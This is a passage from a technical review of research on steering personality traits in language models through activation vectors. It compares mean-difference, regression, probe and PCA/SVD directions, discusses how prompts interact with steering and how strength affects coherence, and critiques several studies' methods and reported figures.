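Frising and Balcells steered the model by adding αr to the activation at the last prompt token in every layer, where r is the trait direction for that layer and α is the steering strength. The output stayed coherent up to a strength of about 0.4 in either direction and became gibberish beyond that. Varying the injection layer made no systematic difference.

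They tested the vectors for extraversion with a forced choice. The model received five extraverted statements, such as "I make friends easily", and five introverted ones, such as "I keep in the background", and had to select the five that fitted it best. The results depended heavily on where the vector came from:

| Steering vector | Effect of raising α from negative to positive |
|---|---|
| Regression, mean of prompt | Selections move steadily from introverted to extraverted |
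| Regression, mean of response | Selections change more gradually but less reliably |
| Regression, last prompt token | Selections level off at about 60% of one kind and 40% of the other |
| SVD | No systematic effect |

The result for the prompt-mean vector is causal evidence, because only the activations changed. The SVD vectors failed, which suggests that a push in an arbitrary direction is not enough. That comparison is fair only if the vectors have similar lengths, and an SVD axis normally has length 1, while a regression vector can be much longer or shorter. The selections had to change in jumps, because a choice of five statements can contain only zero to five extraverted ones.

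*Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* concludes that linear directions are effective probes but weaker steering vectors. However, its evidence of good probing and its evidence of good steering concern different directions. The directions that separated the adjectives came from the last prompt token, and the extraversion vector from that position steered poorly, even though it was injected at the same position. The vector that steered best came from the prompt mean, for which there is no published adjective test.

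The regression vector was fitted to so few distinct scores that it may be closer to the mean difference than one would expect from a regression. Its success therefore may not conflict with the earlier arguments for steering with the mean difference.

The forced choice also overlaps with the training material. Frising and Balcells say five of the ten statements come from the original questionnaire, but their list of its items contains six, two extraverted and four introverted. The prompt-mean vector comes from text in which characters explain how well these and similar statements fit them, so it could be much better at changing a choice among such statements than at changing behaviour. Steering with a vector from descriptions that don't discuss these statements would be a harder test.

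Extraversion may also be easier to steer than some other traits. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta found that agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably to interventions in small Llama models, while neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. Frising and Balcells also write that steering shifts ratings on the questionnaire itself, but they published no figures for this.

### When the prompt already describes a personality

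When Frising and Balcells added the description of an extraverted character to the system prompt, steering stopped working. The model selected statements that matched the description at every steering strength, with both the prompt-mean and response-mean vectors. Frising and Balcells suggest that natural-language instructions take precedence over changes to the activations.

There is a simpler explanation, in which the prompt and the vector both count but the prompt has already settled the answer. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how the two combine. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say various statements that fitted a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. Before each question, they placed up to 128 example answers in the persona's style, and they also steered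 the model with a mean-difference vector. Their formula for the probability p of an answer that fits the persona is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + aα + γNᵏ

The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 when p is 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. On the right, b is the model's initial tendency, α is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constants a, γ and k are fitted to the data, with k below 1 so that each further example adds less. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

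Suppose steering can move the log-odds of an extraverted answer by at most 3 in either direction before the text breaks down. If the log-odds start at 0, steering can move the probability of that answer between 5% and 95%. If a description has already added 8 to the log-odds, the same steering moves the probability only between 99.3% and 99.998%. In a forced choice, the vector would appear to have no effect. Bigelow and colleagues observed this kind of ceiling when the prompt contained many examples, with the persona's answers highly likely at every steering strength.

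Their model concerns averages over yes-or-no questions with examples in the prompt, so applying it to a written character description is an extrapolation. Unlike a strict hierarchy, it predicts that steering should still have an effect when the description is weak or ambiguous, but Frising and Balcells tested a clearly extraverted one.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, arrived at a similar limit from the mathematics of a model's output. They measured how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability q of a set of words associated with it. For a small push, the change in q is the product of three factors:

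- **Capacity:** how much the push changes the output at all.
- **Responsiveness:** how easily the concept's probability can change in the given context, which equals √(q(1 − q)).
- **Alignment:** how well the change in the output matches the concept's words.

Responsiveness is 0.5 when q is 50%, but only about 0.1 when q is 1% or 99%. In experiments with 50 concepts and four models, steering had 95% less effect when responsiveness was low than when all three factors were high. Low alignment could even reverse the effect, so that a vector suppressed its own concept. A strong character description may push q towards 100%, where little further change is possible.

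Prompts can also be stronger than vectors. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), prompting Llama-3.1-8B gave an average trait score of 95.7, compared with 30.2 for a constant mean-difference vector at the same level of coherence. The corresponding scores were 91.5 and 28.9 for a smaller Llama model, and 71.6 and 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. A vector kept weak enough for the text to stay coherent may not be able to undo the effect of a good prompt.

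Prompts do not always override steering. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) steers Gemma-3-27B while a prompt tells it to play an evil persona. The steering vector comes from a probe for preferences between tasks, trained without any persona prompt. When the persona prompt and the choice of tasks appeared in the same message, steering moved the choice rate between 6% and 94%. Steering only one of the two tasks gave a range of 26% to 72%, which narrowed slightly to 31–68% when the persona prompt was moved to an earlier message.

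### Open-ended answers

Frising and Balcells also steered the model on open-ended prompts and judged the answers by reading them, without an LLM judge or a panel of human raters. They saw little change in the answers. They published five sample answers about a difficult decision, at steering strengths from −0.5 to 0.5. The answers at −0.5 and 0.5 are readable, although both strengths exceed in magnitude the limit of 0.4 that they give for coherent text.

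The five stories differ a great deal, but not in any obvious order of extraversion. At −0.5 the narrator makes peace with an angry friend, and at −0.25 advises a boss against a project. Without steering, the story is about moving away for a first job. At 0.25 a freelance writer leaves an "amazing guy" for a project in another city, and the story has chatty asides such as "let's be real". It does sound more outgoing, but the story at 0.5, about a musician who may have to take a stable job, is more literary and no chattier than the unsteered one.

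One answer per strength is too few to distinguish the effect of steering from ordinary variation between answers, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. Scoring several dozen answers at each strength, without telling the judge the strength, would give a much better estimate. Frising and Balcells acknowledge that the signal may be weak because personality shows only subtly in such stories.

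If the effect really is small, this could be because Frising and Balcells changed the activation at only one token, while the answers run to hundreds of words. The situation may also leave little room for personality. In some unsteered replies they published, the smaller Llama 8B answers a dissatisfied customer under different descriptions of Tony Soprano. It is conciliatory throughout, even when the description says that he insults people. When asked to name the primary colours, the model complained about the "basic art question" before answering. Personality therefore showed more clearly in its reply to an instruction for which they had expected personality to matter little.

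The customer-service replies fit their suggestion that prompts and vectors both have little effect in some situations. The replies also fit experiments by Shafran and Geva, in which steering mostly raised the probability of words that were already plausible. At strengths that preserved fluency, the most likely 2.5% of tokens received about 94.5% of the increase in probability. If an apology is the only likely start to a reply, a vector may have few extraverted or introverted alternatives to promote.

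Blas and colleagues found that mean-difference vectors could beat personality prompts in open-ended text, so steering is not always weak there. Frising and Balcells suggest possible reasons for the weak effects of their own vectors. Each vector averages over many different characters and questionnaire items, and the resulting average personality may not correspond to anything coherent in the model. A trait might also occupy several dimensions or have no linear representation. They propose working with single questionnaire items instead of whole traits.

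### What a probe can establish

An accurate probe shows that a linear formula can extract information about a trait from the activations. Later layers may not use that information, or may use it in a different form. A probe can also rely on features that correlate with the trait but don't influence how the model expresses it.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) gives an example from outside personality research. It covers probes for capitulation, in which a model gives up its answer, and reports what happens when a probe's direction is removed from the activations. In one small Qwen model, the probe scored 0.632, well above probes trained on shuffled labels, but removing its direction had no effect. Removal also had no effect in a second model, where the probe scored 0.710. In a third model, where the probe scored 0.778, removal reduced the share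 of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. A probe's score can therefore be statistically significant even when removing its direction has no detectable effect on the behaviour. Three models are too few to show how accurate a probe must be before removal has an effect.

An accurate probe doesn't necessarily give a good steering direction. Sadeghi and Becker compared their best probes with the mean difference at steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. The probes for truthfulness and sentiment were about equally accurate, but steering with the probe direction had 21–64% of the effect of the mean difference for truthfulness and 99–111% for sentiment. Much of the good result for sentiment came from using different kinds of text for probing and steering.

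Shafran and Geva's findings suggest one reason for the gap. A model's output responds mainly to changes in a small part of activation space, which has an effective size of about 1% of the space's dimensions and varies with context. Ordinary probes often relied on directions outside this part. Training probes on only the most influential directions raised the median steering score by between 17% and 118%, depending on the model, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

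Sheta found that activation addition could reliably raise and lower all of the Big Five personality traits in small Llama models, while steering with probe directions gave partial control at best. In *The Steerable Self*, a closely related study, the probe vectors were unreliable even though both methods had the same best layers, so a poor choice of layer is unlikely to explain the difference.

Successful steering shows that adding a vector affects later layers, but the model may still produce extraverted text by other means when it plays an extraverted character. One could test this by removing the component along the extraversion direction while the model plays such a character and checking whether it becomes less extraverted. Frising and Balcells only added vectors, so their results don't show whether this happens.

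## What variance-based methods find in collections of traits

When Frising and Balcells ran SVD on the activations from their fictional characters, the leading axes did not steer the model. Other researchers have run almost the same calculation and found axes that make sense as dimensions of personality. The main difference is what each row of the matrix represented.

### What a row stands for

If each row in a PCA is the activation from one persona answering one prompt, the leading axis may describe topic or length rather than personality. A researcher can instead compute a mean-difference vector for each of many traits and use those vectors as the rows. If every vector averages over the same prompts, most of the variation in topic disappears before PCA.

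In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, formality varied so much between texts that the leading axis was (0.53, 0.85), far from the extraversion direction (1, 0). Averaging over 1,500 independent texts cuts the variance of formality from 1 to 1/1,500. If the traits themselves differ along the extraversion direction with a variance of 1, the leading axis of the averages is about (1.000, 0.001).

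Averaging can't remove other features that consistently change with the trait. If an instruction to be shy also makes the model less formal, the vector for shyness will include some informality. The procedure also isn't fully unsupervised, because the researcher needs the trait labels to build the rows. PCA then summarises only how the trait vectors differ from one another.

### 179 traits in Llama 3 8B

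For *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (December 2024), Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky collected 179 trait words and wrote a system prompt for each. For "introverted", they told the model to prefer solitude, speak in a reserved way and avoid large social gatherings. They used an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B so that it would also play unpleasant characters.

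For each trait, they ran the model on 1,500 Alpaca prompts with and without the trait instruction and recorded activations at layer 18, where they had seen the largest effect on personality. The mean difference between the two sets of activations gave one vector of 4,096 numbers per trait. Each vector also includes the effect that persona instructions have regardless of the trait. PCA removes this shared effect by subtracting the average of the 179 vectors.

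The researchers then ranked the traits by the angle between their vectors and each of the first five axes. These are some of the traits at the two ends:

| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | neglectful, uninterested, apathetic | strategic thinker, visionary pragmatist, planner |
| 2 | amiable, outgoing, sociable | unsympathetic, rigid thinker, loner |
| 3 | passive, timid, shy | vengeful, bold, competitive |
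| 4 | fragile, sensitive, emotional | spontaneous, unsystematic, practical thinker |
| 5 | violent, torturous, murderous | arrogant, conventional, perfectionist |

The first axis has carelessness and indifference at one end and planning at the other. The second runs from sociability to detachment. Both are easy to recognise. The first resembles conscientiousness with some apathy mixed in, and the second combines extraversion with agreeableness, so neither is a Big Five trait. The fourth axis is hard to name. The trait closest to it has a cosine of only 0.47 with the axis, compared with 0.73 for "neglectful" on the first.

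The axes also depend on which words are in the list. Allbert and colleagues sorted the traits into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors. One cluster consists of 14 cruel, criminal or otherwise alarming traits, and the fifth axis mostly separates these from the rest. A list without them would have had a different fifth axis. Near-duplicates such as "creative" and "creative thinker" count twice, which gives their shared direction more weight.

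Most of the clusters look sensible. One contains analytical, logical, rational and scientific, and another contains altruistic, compassionate, empathetic and sympathetic. But "homebody" is in the same cluster as "outgoing" and "adventurous", which suggests a problem with either the prompt for that trait or the clustering.

The researchers also looked for the traits nearest to the alarming cluster, as possible precursors of harmful behaviour. In a PCA plot, the five nearest were competitive, confident, determined, bold and tenacious. With t-SNE, another method of plotting such vectors in two dimensions, they were vindictive, Machiavellian, independent, manipulative and self-centred. The two lists share no traits, so these results are not good evidence that the model represents confidence as close to cruelty.

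### Replacing the component along a trait

Allbert and colleagues also steered the model, with a rule that differs from simply adding a vector:

a′ = a − (a·r)r + αm r

Here a is the activation, r is the trait's vector, and m is the average of a·r over the activations recorded with the trait instruction. The second term removes the component along r and the last term adds back a fixed amount, so every activation ends up with the same reading, αm. For example, with the earlier direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), m = 5 and α = 1.3, the activations (1, 2, 3) and (2, 5, −1) start with readings of 3 and 0.4, and both end up at 6.5. Adding the same vector to both would have kept the gap of 2.6 between their readings.

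This rule works only if r has length 1. The paper defines r as the difference between two averages, which can have any length. If r had length 2, the rule would subtract four times the component along r instead of removing it. The researchers presumably rescaled r to length 1 first, since they adapted the rule from a formula that uses a unit vector.

They found that α worked between 1.3 and 1.4. Lower values hardly changed the output, and higher ones garbled it. This range is of little use for interpreting other studies, because here α multiplies the whole reading m, not just the difference that the trait makes. If the average reading is 4 without the trait instruction and 5 with it, an α of 1.4 sets the reading to 7, a shift three times as large as the one the instruction produces. If the two averages were −6 and −5, the same α would set the reading to −7 and push the model away from the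 trait. Adding a multiple of the difference to the neutral average avoids this problem.

The evidence that the steering worked is a handful of sample answers to a question about how a company should enter a new market. The shy answer stammers and gets stuck repeating "you know", while the narcissistic one calls its author a "benevolent genius". Both clearly differ in style from the unsteered answer, but there are no trait scores or ratings to show how often the method works or how much it harms the content.

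### Two descriptions of the same study

Frising and Balcells cite this work as an example of SVD and write that it "used a single direction for personality representation as well". According to its own text, however, the work computes one mean-difference direction for each of 179 traits and applies PCA only afterwards.

Part of this may be loose wording, since SVD and PCA are nearly the same calculation and "a single direction" could mean one direction per trait. In their introduction, Frising and Balcells describe the method accurately, as a contrast between a trait's presence and its absence. But they also cite the study as agreeing with their observation that the direction of greatest variance contains no information about traits. The study doesn't support that, because its leading axes did separate traits recognisably, as a result of using trait vectors as the rows. The two results are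 compatible, since they come from different matrices.

### The probabilities of 100 adjectives

In *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) applied SVD to a matrix of log-probabilities rather than activations. Each row corresponds to a personal story, and each column to one of 100 adjectives that Goldberg chose as markers of the Big Five. The researchers showed a language model each story and asked for one adjective to describe its author. Each entry is the log-probability that the model would answer with that column's adjective. For adjectives of several tokens, they added the tokens' log-probabilities.

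They first subtracted each adjective's average log-probability. Without this step, the leading axis would mostly have described how common the words are. In Llama-3.1-70B, the average was −5.7 for "introverted" and −20.0 for "unenvious", so the second word is typically more than a million times less likely, whatever the story.

The first five axes accounted for 74.3% of the variance, with a clear drop after the fifth. Suh and colleagues matched them, in order, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness. They checked the match by predicting whether each story's author was high or low on a trait from the sign of the story's position on the matching axis. The predictions were correct for 90% of stories for extraversion, 82% for agreeableness, 80% for both openness and conscientiousness, and 73% for neuroticism, compared with about 50% for guessing.

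The adjectives themselves match less well. Of the 20 with the most extreme weights on the openness axis, nine are extraversion words and only four are openness words. "Intellectual" and "deep" are on the same side of the axis as "uncreative" and "shallow". "Careless" has the largest weight on the extraversion axis.

It is not very surprising that the analysis found five axes resembling the Big Five, because the data were built around those traits. GPT-4 wrote the 208 stories, with instructions to write as a character who was high or low on each of the five traits, in all 32 combinations. The traits were therefore the main planned difference between the rows, and the columns were adjectives selected to measure them. Suh and colleagues say their method imposes no predefined taxonomy, which is true of the SVD but not of the data. The result shows that a model can infer from a story which traits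 GPT-4 was trying to portray, and that it connects them with mostly appropriate adjectives. Stories by real people would be a harder test, since they differ in many other ways.

Labels improved accuracy even with such favourable data. On held-out stories, the SVD axes from Llama-3.1-70B predicted the traits with an average accuracy of 79.1%. A regression with an L1 penalty, trained on the labels and the same log-probabilities, reached 91.2%.

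This is evidence about which words the model associates with which stories. It provides little evidence about the residual stream, because many different internal arrangements could produce the same output probabilities. Each axis is a list of 100 adjective weights, so one can't project an activation onto it or add it to an activation.

A more recent study suggests that a model's output and its activations can be structured quite differently. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-8B-Base towards 24 traits, including self-preservation and honesty. They measured how each fine-tuning shifted the average activation at layer 31 on 50 neutral prompts. A factor analysis of behaviour had given six factors, but only one, empathy, reappeared among the main axes of these shifts more clearly than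 chance would predict. Traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. The study covers one small model and one way of inducing traits, but it is a good reason not to infer directions in activation space from patterns in answers.

### Later collections of trait and emotion vectors

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the analysis of 179 traits. It uses 385 scales, each with a named trait at either end, such as "joyful" and "miserable". Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct responded to everyday scenarios as fictional characters known for one of the two traits, and an LLM judge discarded responses that did not clearly show that trait. Each scale's vector is the difference between the mean activations for its two ends at layer 20. Because the model plays a character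 at both ends, the subtraction cancels the general effect of playing a character.

The first axis explained 37% of the variance among these vectors, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. The first separates precise, knowledgeable and diligent from vague, ignorant and lazy. The second separates warm, friendly and cheerful from cold, unfriendly and grumpy. These two axes closely resemble the first two in Llama 3 8B, in the same order, although the traits, prompts and model were different. Geng and colleagues point out that they also match the intellectual and social dimensions that psychologists found in 1968 from people's judgements of trait words.

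The researchers also compared the model's vectors with human ratings, which is a stronger check than the names of the axes. Volunteers had rated 2,000 fictional characters on the same scales. For each pair of scales, the researchers compared the correlation between the human ratings with the similarity between the model's vectors. Across almost 74,000 pairs, these two measures correlated at 0.77, and at 0.71 after near-synonyms were excluded. Some of this agreement could come from what the model knows about the named characters. On the 220 scales where the researchers could compare methods, leaving out the names reduced the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64, so most of the agreement does not depend on the names.

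The vectors also worked as rough probes on new text. Geng and colleagues projected quoted dialogue from 256 other characters onto all 385 directions. The median correlation between a character's projections and the human ratings was 0.33. Some of the errors are understandable. For example, people rate Little John as warm, but his blunt lines gave a cold, self-interested profile. The researchers did not steer with the vectors, so it is unknown whether the model uses these directions when it generates text.

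Extraversion is not one of the two leading axes, even though the collection covers much of personality. Explaining 90% of the variance takes 21 axes. Someone who wants to steer extraversion would do better to use the vector for an extraversion scale than to rely on PCA to produce one.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used PCA on two different matrices, which allows a clear comparison. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by taking the average activation on its stories and subtracting the average across all emotions. They then ran PCA on activations from emotionally neutral text, treated the leading axes, enough to cover half the variance, as confounds, and removed them from the emotion vectors.

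Sofroniew and colleagues then ran PCA on the emotion vectors. The first axis explained 26% of the variance and ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. The second explained 15% and ran from calm to intense ones. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, position on the first axis had a correlation of 0.81 with rated pleasantness, and position on the second had a correlation of 0.66 with rated intensity. The researchers did not find this surprising, and expected that a simple word-embedding model might show something similar. The leading axes were the main finding here, although they had been a nuisance in the earlier matrix.

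*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found the same first two axes in a Gemma model without chat training. They explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, and a third axis explained 11.6%. The second and third shares are so close that a small change in the data can rotate those axes into each other, so the exact direction of the second is risky to interpret. In Claude, too, the intensity of an emotion was spread over the second and third axes, depending on the layer.

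All these percentages describe variation among averaged vectors, which is a small part of the variation in ordinary use. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the components found among character-role vectors explained only 19–34% of the variance in activations from ordinary chat responses.

### When the rows are traits and it still fails

One row per trait does not guarantee a useful result. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) clustered 2,818 trait adjectives by their sentence embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. The clusters seemed to follow basic features of the words more than psychological concepts. Each row came from a single word rather than from examples of behaviour, so differences in the words' form could not average out.

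In the fine-tuned models of Hunter and colleagues, all 276 pairs of trait vectors had a positive cosine, even when the two traits were opposites in behaviour. Every fine-tuning had moved the model in a common direction, which made up about half the length of each vector. SVD without centring would probably have returned this direction first, although it reflects the effect of fine-tuning in general and not a particular trait. Subtracting the average vector removes it, but the missing behavioural factors show that the remaining variation need not be organised by personality as people understand it.

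A leading axis can also be psychologically meaningful but too general for steering a single trait. *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025) used language models to analyse three classic sets of trait words. The general factor ran from socially undesirable to desirable traits and correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in the original data. Steering a model along such an axis to make it more agreeable might also make it more diligent, calm and honest.

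Variance-based methods therefore find a trait only when the rows vary more in that trait than in anything else. A researcher can arrange this by knowing which texts show the trait, but that knowledge is already enough to compute the mean difference directly. PCA is more useful for studying how a large number of mean-difference vectors relate to one another.

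## Experiments that steer one trait at a time

A researcher who has a mean-difference vector for a trait still has to decide where to add it and how strongly. A poor choice can make a good vector look useless or turn the model's output into gibberish.

### The choices in an intervention

Most studies add the vector at one layer near the middle of the model. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, steered eleven models towards concepts such as joy and evil. They found that steering at middle and late layers promoted words more closely tied to the concept than steering at early layers did. The best layer varies between models and traits, so researchers usually have to search for it.

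Researchers must also choose which tokens to steer. Frising and Balcells steered only at the last token of the prompt, while others steer at every prompt token, or at every token of the answer as the model writes it. Steering during the answer applies the vector again at each step, so it probably has more effect at the same strength.

What the steering strength α means depends on how the researcher scales the vector. If the vector has length 1, α is the length of the shift. The same α can then be a large shift in one model and a negligible one in another, because activation lengths differ greatly between models.

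A negative α should lower the trait if low and high levels of the trait lie in opposite directions. Directional ablation instead removes the component along the trait direction, which sets every activation's reading to 0. The result is the same for v and −v, so ablation cannot both raise and lower a trait. Sheta found that ablation gave partial control at best in the small Llama models where addition worked in both directions. *The Steerable Self* reports that addition raised an LLM judge's average scores by about 25% at the best layer.

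### Why too much strength produces incoherent text

Each part of a transformer layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. When α is large, αv makes up almost all of the vector, so after rescaling there is little left of the original activation. The two activations from the earlier example with v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) show the effect:

| α | First activation | Second activation | Cosine between them |
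|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 5, −1) | 0.44 |
| 2 | (2.2, 2, 4.6) | (3.2, 5, 0.6) | 0.61 |
| 10 | (7, 2, 11) | (8, 5, 7) | 0.92 |
| 100 | (61, 2, 83) | (62, 5, 79) | 0.999 |

At α = 100, the later layers receive nearly the same input in both cases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that adding the vector at every token makes the next-token probabilities approach a fixed distribution as α grows, whatever the prompt. With their joy vector at α = 200, the most likely next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", so the output was still about joy but no longer responded to the question.

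Text usually breaks down well before this limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which steering with strength α multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M is the token's average log-probability in the high-trait contexts minus its average in the low-trait contexts.

For example, suppose the next word is "book" with a probability of 90%, "friends" with 9% and "party" with 1%, and M is 0, 1 and 2 respectively. At α = 2.25, the probabilities are about 34%, 32% and 34%. At α = 5, they are about 0.4%, 6% and 94%. The probability of "friends" therefore rises and then falls as α increases. A moderate strength makes several extraverted continuations plausible, but a high one almost always produces the most extreme word, whether or not it fits the text.

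Even weak steering makes a language model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. In the simplified model, the increase in loss is proportional to α² when the steering strength α is near zero, so doubling a small α quadruples the increase. Measurements on a million tokens of web text showed the predicted U-shaped loss curve around α = 0 in every language model tested.

The simplified model also implies that the trait's words keep getting more likely as α rises, but judges' trait scores often fall again at high strengths. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20. Coherence and relevance fell steadily, while trait scores peaked at low to moderate values and then dropped, probably because garbled text expresses most traits poorly.

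Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, published sample answers that show the same pattern. They told Qwen2.5-7B to be humorous, asked it how to recycle household items, and added a humour vector as well. The judge scored both qualities from 0 to 100:

| α | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 78 |
| 1.0 | 91 | 46 |
| 1.5 | 87 | 11 |
| 2.0 | 69 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 56 | 0.3 |

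By α = 2.5, much of the answer consists of the word "like". The prompt had already made the model funny, so steering raised humour by at most three points, while it lowered coherence by 32.

### A fixed layer plus one chosen for each prompt

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) steered each of the Big Five traits in five models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. They took their texts from Big5-Chat, a dataset with high and low examples of each trait. They report using 5,000 high and 5,000 low texts per trait, which adds up to 50,000, but the paper gives the total as 20,000.

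At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of every text, standardised each coordinate to the same average and spread, and computed the mean difference between high and low texts. They then averaged these differences over the layers, giving more weight to layers that separated the two groups well. They projected the resulting five vectors onto their main shared axes and rescaled each to length 1.

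Two of these steps are questionable. Standardising divides each coordinate of the mean difference by its standard deviation, and the paper doesn't mention undoing this before steering. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, regression would divide by the standard deviation twice, so the resulting vector may lie partway between a mean-difference direction and a regression direction. Averaging over layers also relies on a trait having a similar direction throughout the model. Izawa and colleagues found that persona directions in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B changed sharply at layer 14 and then stayed stable, so an average over all layers would mix different directions.

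To choose a fixed layer for each trait, Bhandari and colleagues added a tiny amount of the trait's vector at each layer while the model processed neutral prompts. They picked the layer with the largest effect on the next-token probabilities, using a score that combined two measures of distance with how often the most likely token changed. For each new prompt, they also found the layer where the vector changed the output most. The hybrid method steers at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 on the fixed one and 0.2 on the other. Both layers are chosen by how much the output changes, whether or not the change is in the trait.

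They set α as high as they could while keeping average fluency at 3.5 or more on a five-point scale, which gave values from 4 to 12. To measure the traits, they asked the model questions based on a Big Five questionnaire in the style of an interview, and a GPT model rated each answer from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with each cell giving the scores for downward steering, no steering and upward steering:

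| Trait | Trait score | High–low gap | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.8 / 3.6 / 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 / 4.7 / 5.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 / 3.5 / 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 / 4.7 / 4.8 |
| Extraversion | 1.5 / 2.7 / 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 / 5.0 / 4.9 |
| Agreeableness | 1.3 / 4.2 / 4.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 / 4.7 / 4.7 |
| Neuroticism | 1.0 / 1.6 / 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 / 4.3 / 3.4 |

The average gap is 2.64 points out of a possible 4. Much of it comes from moving the model away from its usual agreeable and calm style. Steering lowered agreeableness by 2.9 points but raised it by only 0.3, because it started at 4.2. Steering raised neuroticism by 2.4 points and lowered it by 0.6.

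Fluency fell most when steering made the model's answers careless or anxious. A sample answer with low conscientiousness, about writing an essay for a test, moves from winging it to playing video games and ends with "My brain hurts! I wanna sleep!" It is unclear how much of this is damage from steering and how much is a good imitation of a careless student. The fluency prompt printed in the paper asks the judge to rate the trait instead of fluency. The fluency scores probably came from another prompt, since the answers with low neuroticism got 1.0 for the trait and 5.0 for fluency. The criterion for fluency is therefore unclear.

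Average gaps in the other four models ranged from 2.3 to 2.8. One vector, meant to make Qwen more agreeable, instead lowered its agreeableness score from 3.9 to 3.7. Llama's average gap was smaller on situational questions, at about 2.1. One question offered a choice between meeting friends at a café and reading alone. The unsteered model and the one steered towards introversion chose to read, while the one steered towards extraversion chose the café.

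Bhandari and colleagues also steered with only the fixed layer or only the layer chosen for each prompt:

| Model | Both layers | Fixed layer only | Prompt-specific layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.64 | 1.47 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.80 | 2.06 | 1.60 |

The last Gemma figure is the average of the five trait gaps in the paper, although the paper itself reports 1.8. In Llama, the prompt-specific layer had almost no effect on openness (0.1) or neuroticism (0.2).

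The hybrid's advantage is surprisingly large. If the effects added up, dividing a fixed strength between the two layers would give Llama a gap of 0.8 × 1.47 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 1.37, slightly less than the fixed layer alone. Steering at two layers may produce effects that reinforce each other. But the hybrid may also have applied more steering in total, because the paper's formula for the final step adds the full vector at every chosen layer, without the weights. A comparison at equal fluency would help settle this, but the paper gives no fluency scores for the single-layer versions.

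### The cost on knowledge and reasoning tests

Bhandari and colleagues checked whether steering damaged other abilities by giving the steered models two multiple-choice tests: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which requires harder reasoning. Without steering, Llama-3-8B scored 69.3% on MMLU and 84% on ARC. Across the ten steering conditions, MMLU scores changed by −2.2 to +0.5 percentage points and ARC scores by −6 to +2.

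They write that they used 500 ARC questions, but all eleven of Llama's scores are even whole numbers from 78% to 86%. With 500 questions, each answer is worth 0.2 points, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence for every score to be a multiple of 2. With 50 questions, each answer is worth exactly 2 points. The interpretation of the largest drop depends on which number is right:

| | 50 questions | 500 questions |
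|---|---|---|
| Answers lost in a 6-point drop | 3 | 30 |
| Standard error of a score of 84% | 5.2 points | 1.6 points |

The drop would almost certainly be real if the test had 500 questions, but it could easily be chance if there were only 50, and a test that small couldn't rule out a substantial loss. The MMLU sample also seems small, because nine of the eleven scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 218. If that is the sample size, the largest drop is about five questions.

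Accuracy fell more in the other two models. In Ministral-8B, MMLU fell by up to 5.4 points and ARC by up to 9, and in Gemma-3-4B the largest drops were 3.9 and 6. Their ARC scores move in steps of 1 point, which would fit a test of 100 questions. Across the three models, 23 of the 30 steered ARC scores were below the unsteered score and 3 were above it. The 30 results are not independent, since each model has a single baseline, but the pattern suggests that steering does reduce accuracy. These tests used α = 4 for Llama and 6 for the other two, at the lower end of the range of strengths in the study, so the strongest steering could reduce accuracy further.

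Multiple-choice tests can also miss serious damage. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of six personas, even when the steering was so strong that the models could no longer write coherent answers. This is probably because choosing a letter takes one token, while in a long answer each odd word becomes part of the context for the next word. Scores on an instruction-following test fell somewhat, but only after coherence had collapsed.

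### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering damages coherence because the residual stream contains everything the model has computed so far. A mean difference computed there may include many differences unrelated to the persona. They therefore looked for the components that produce the persona and found a few attention heads. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream.

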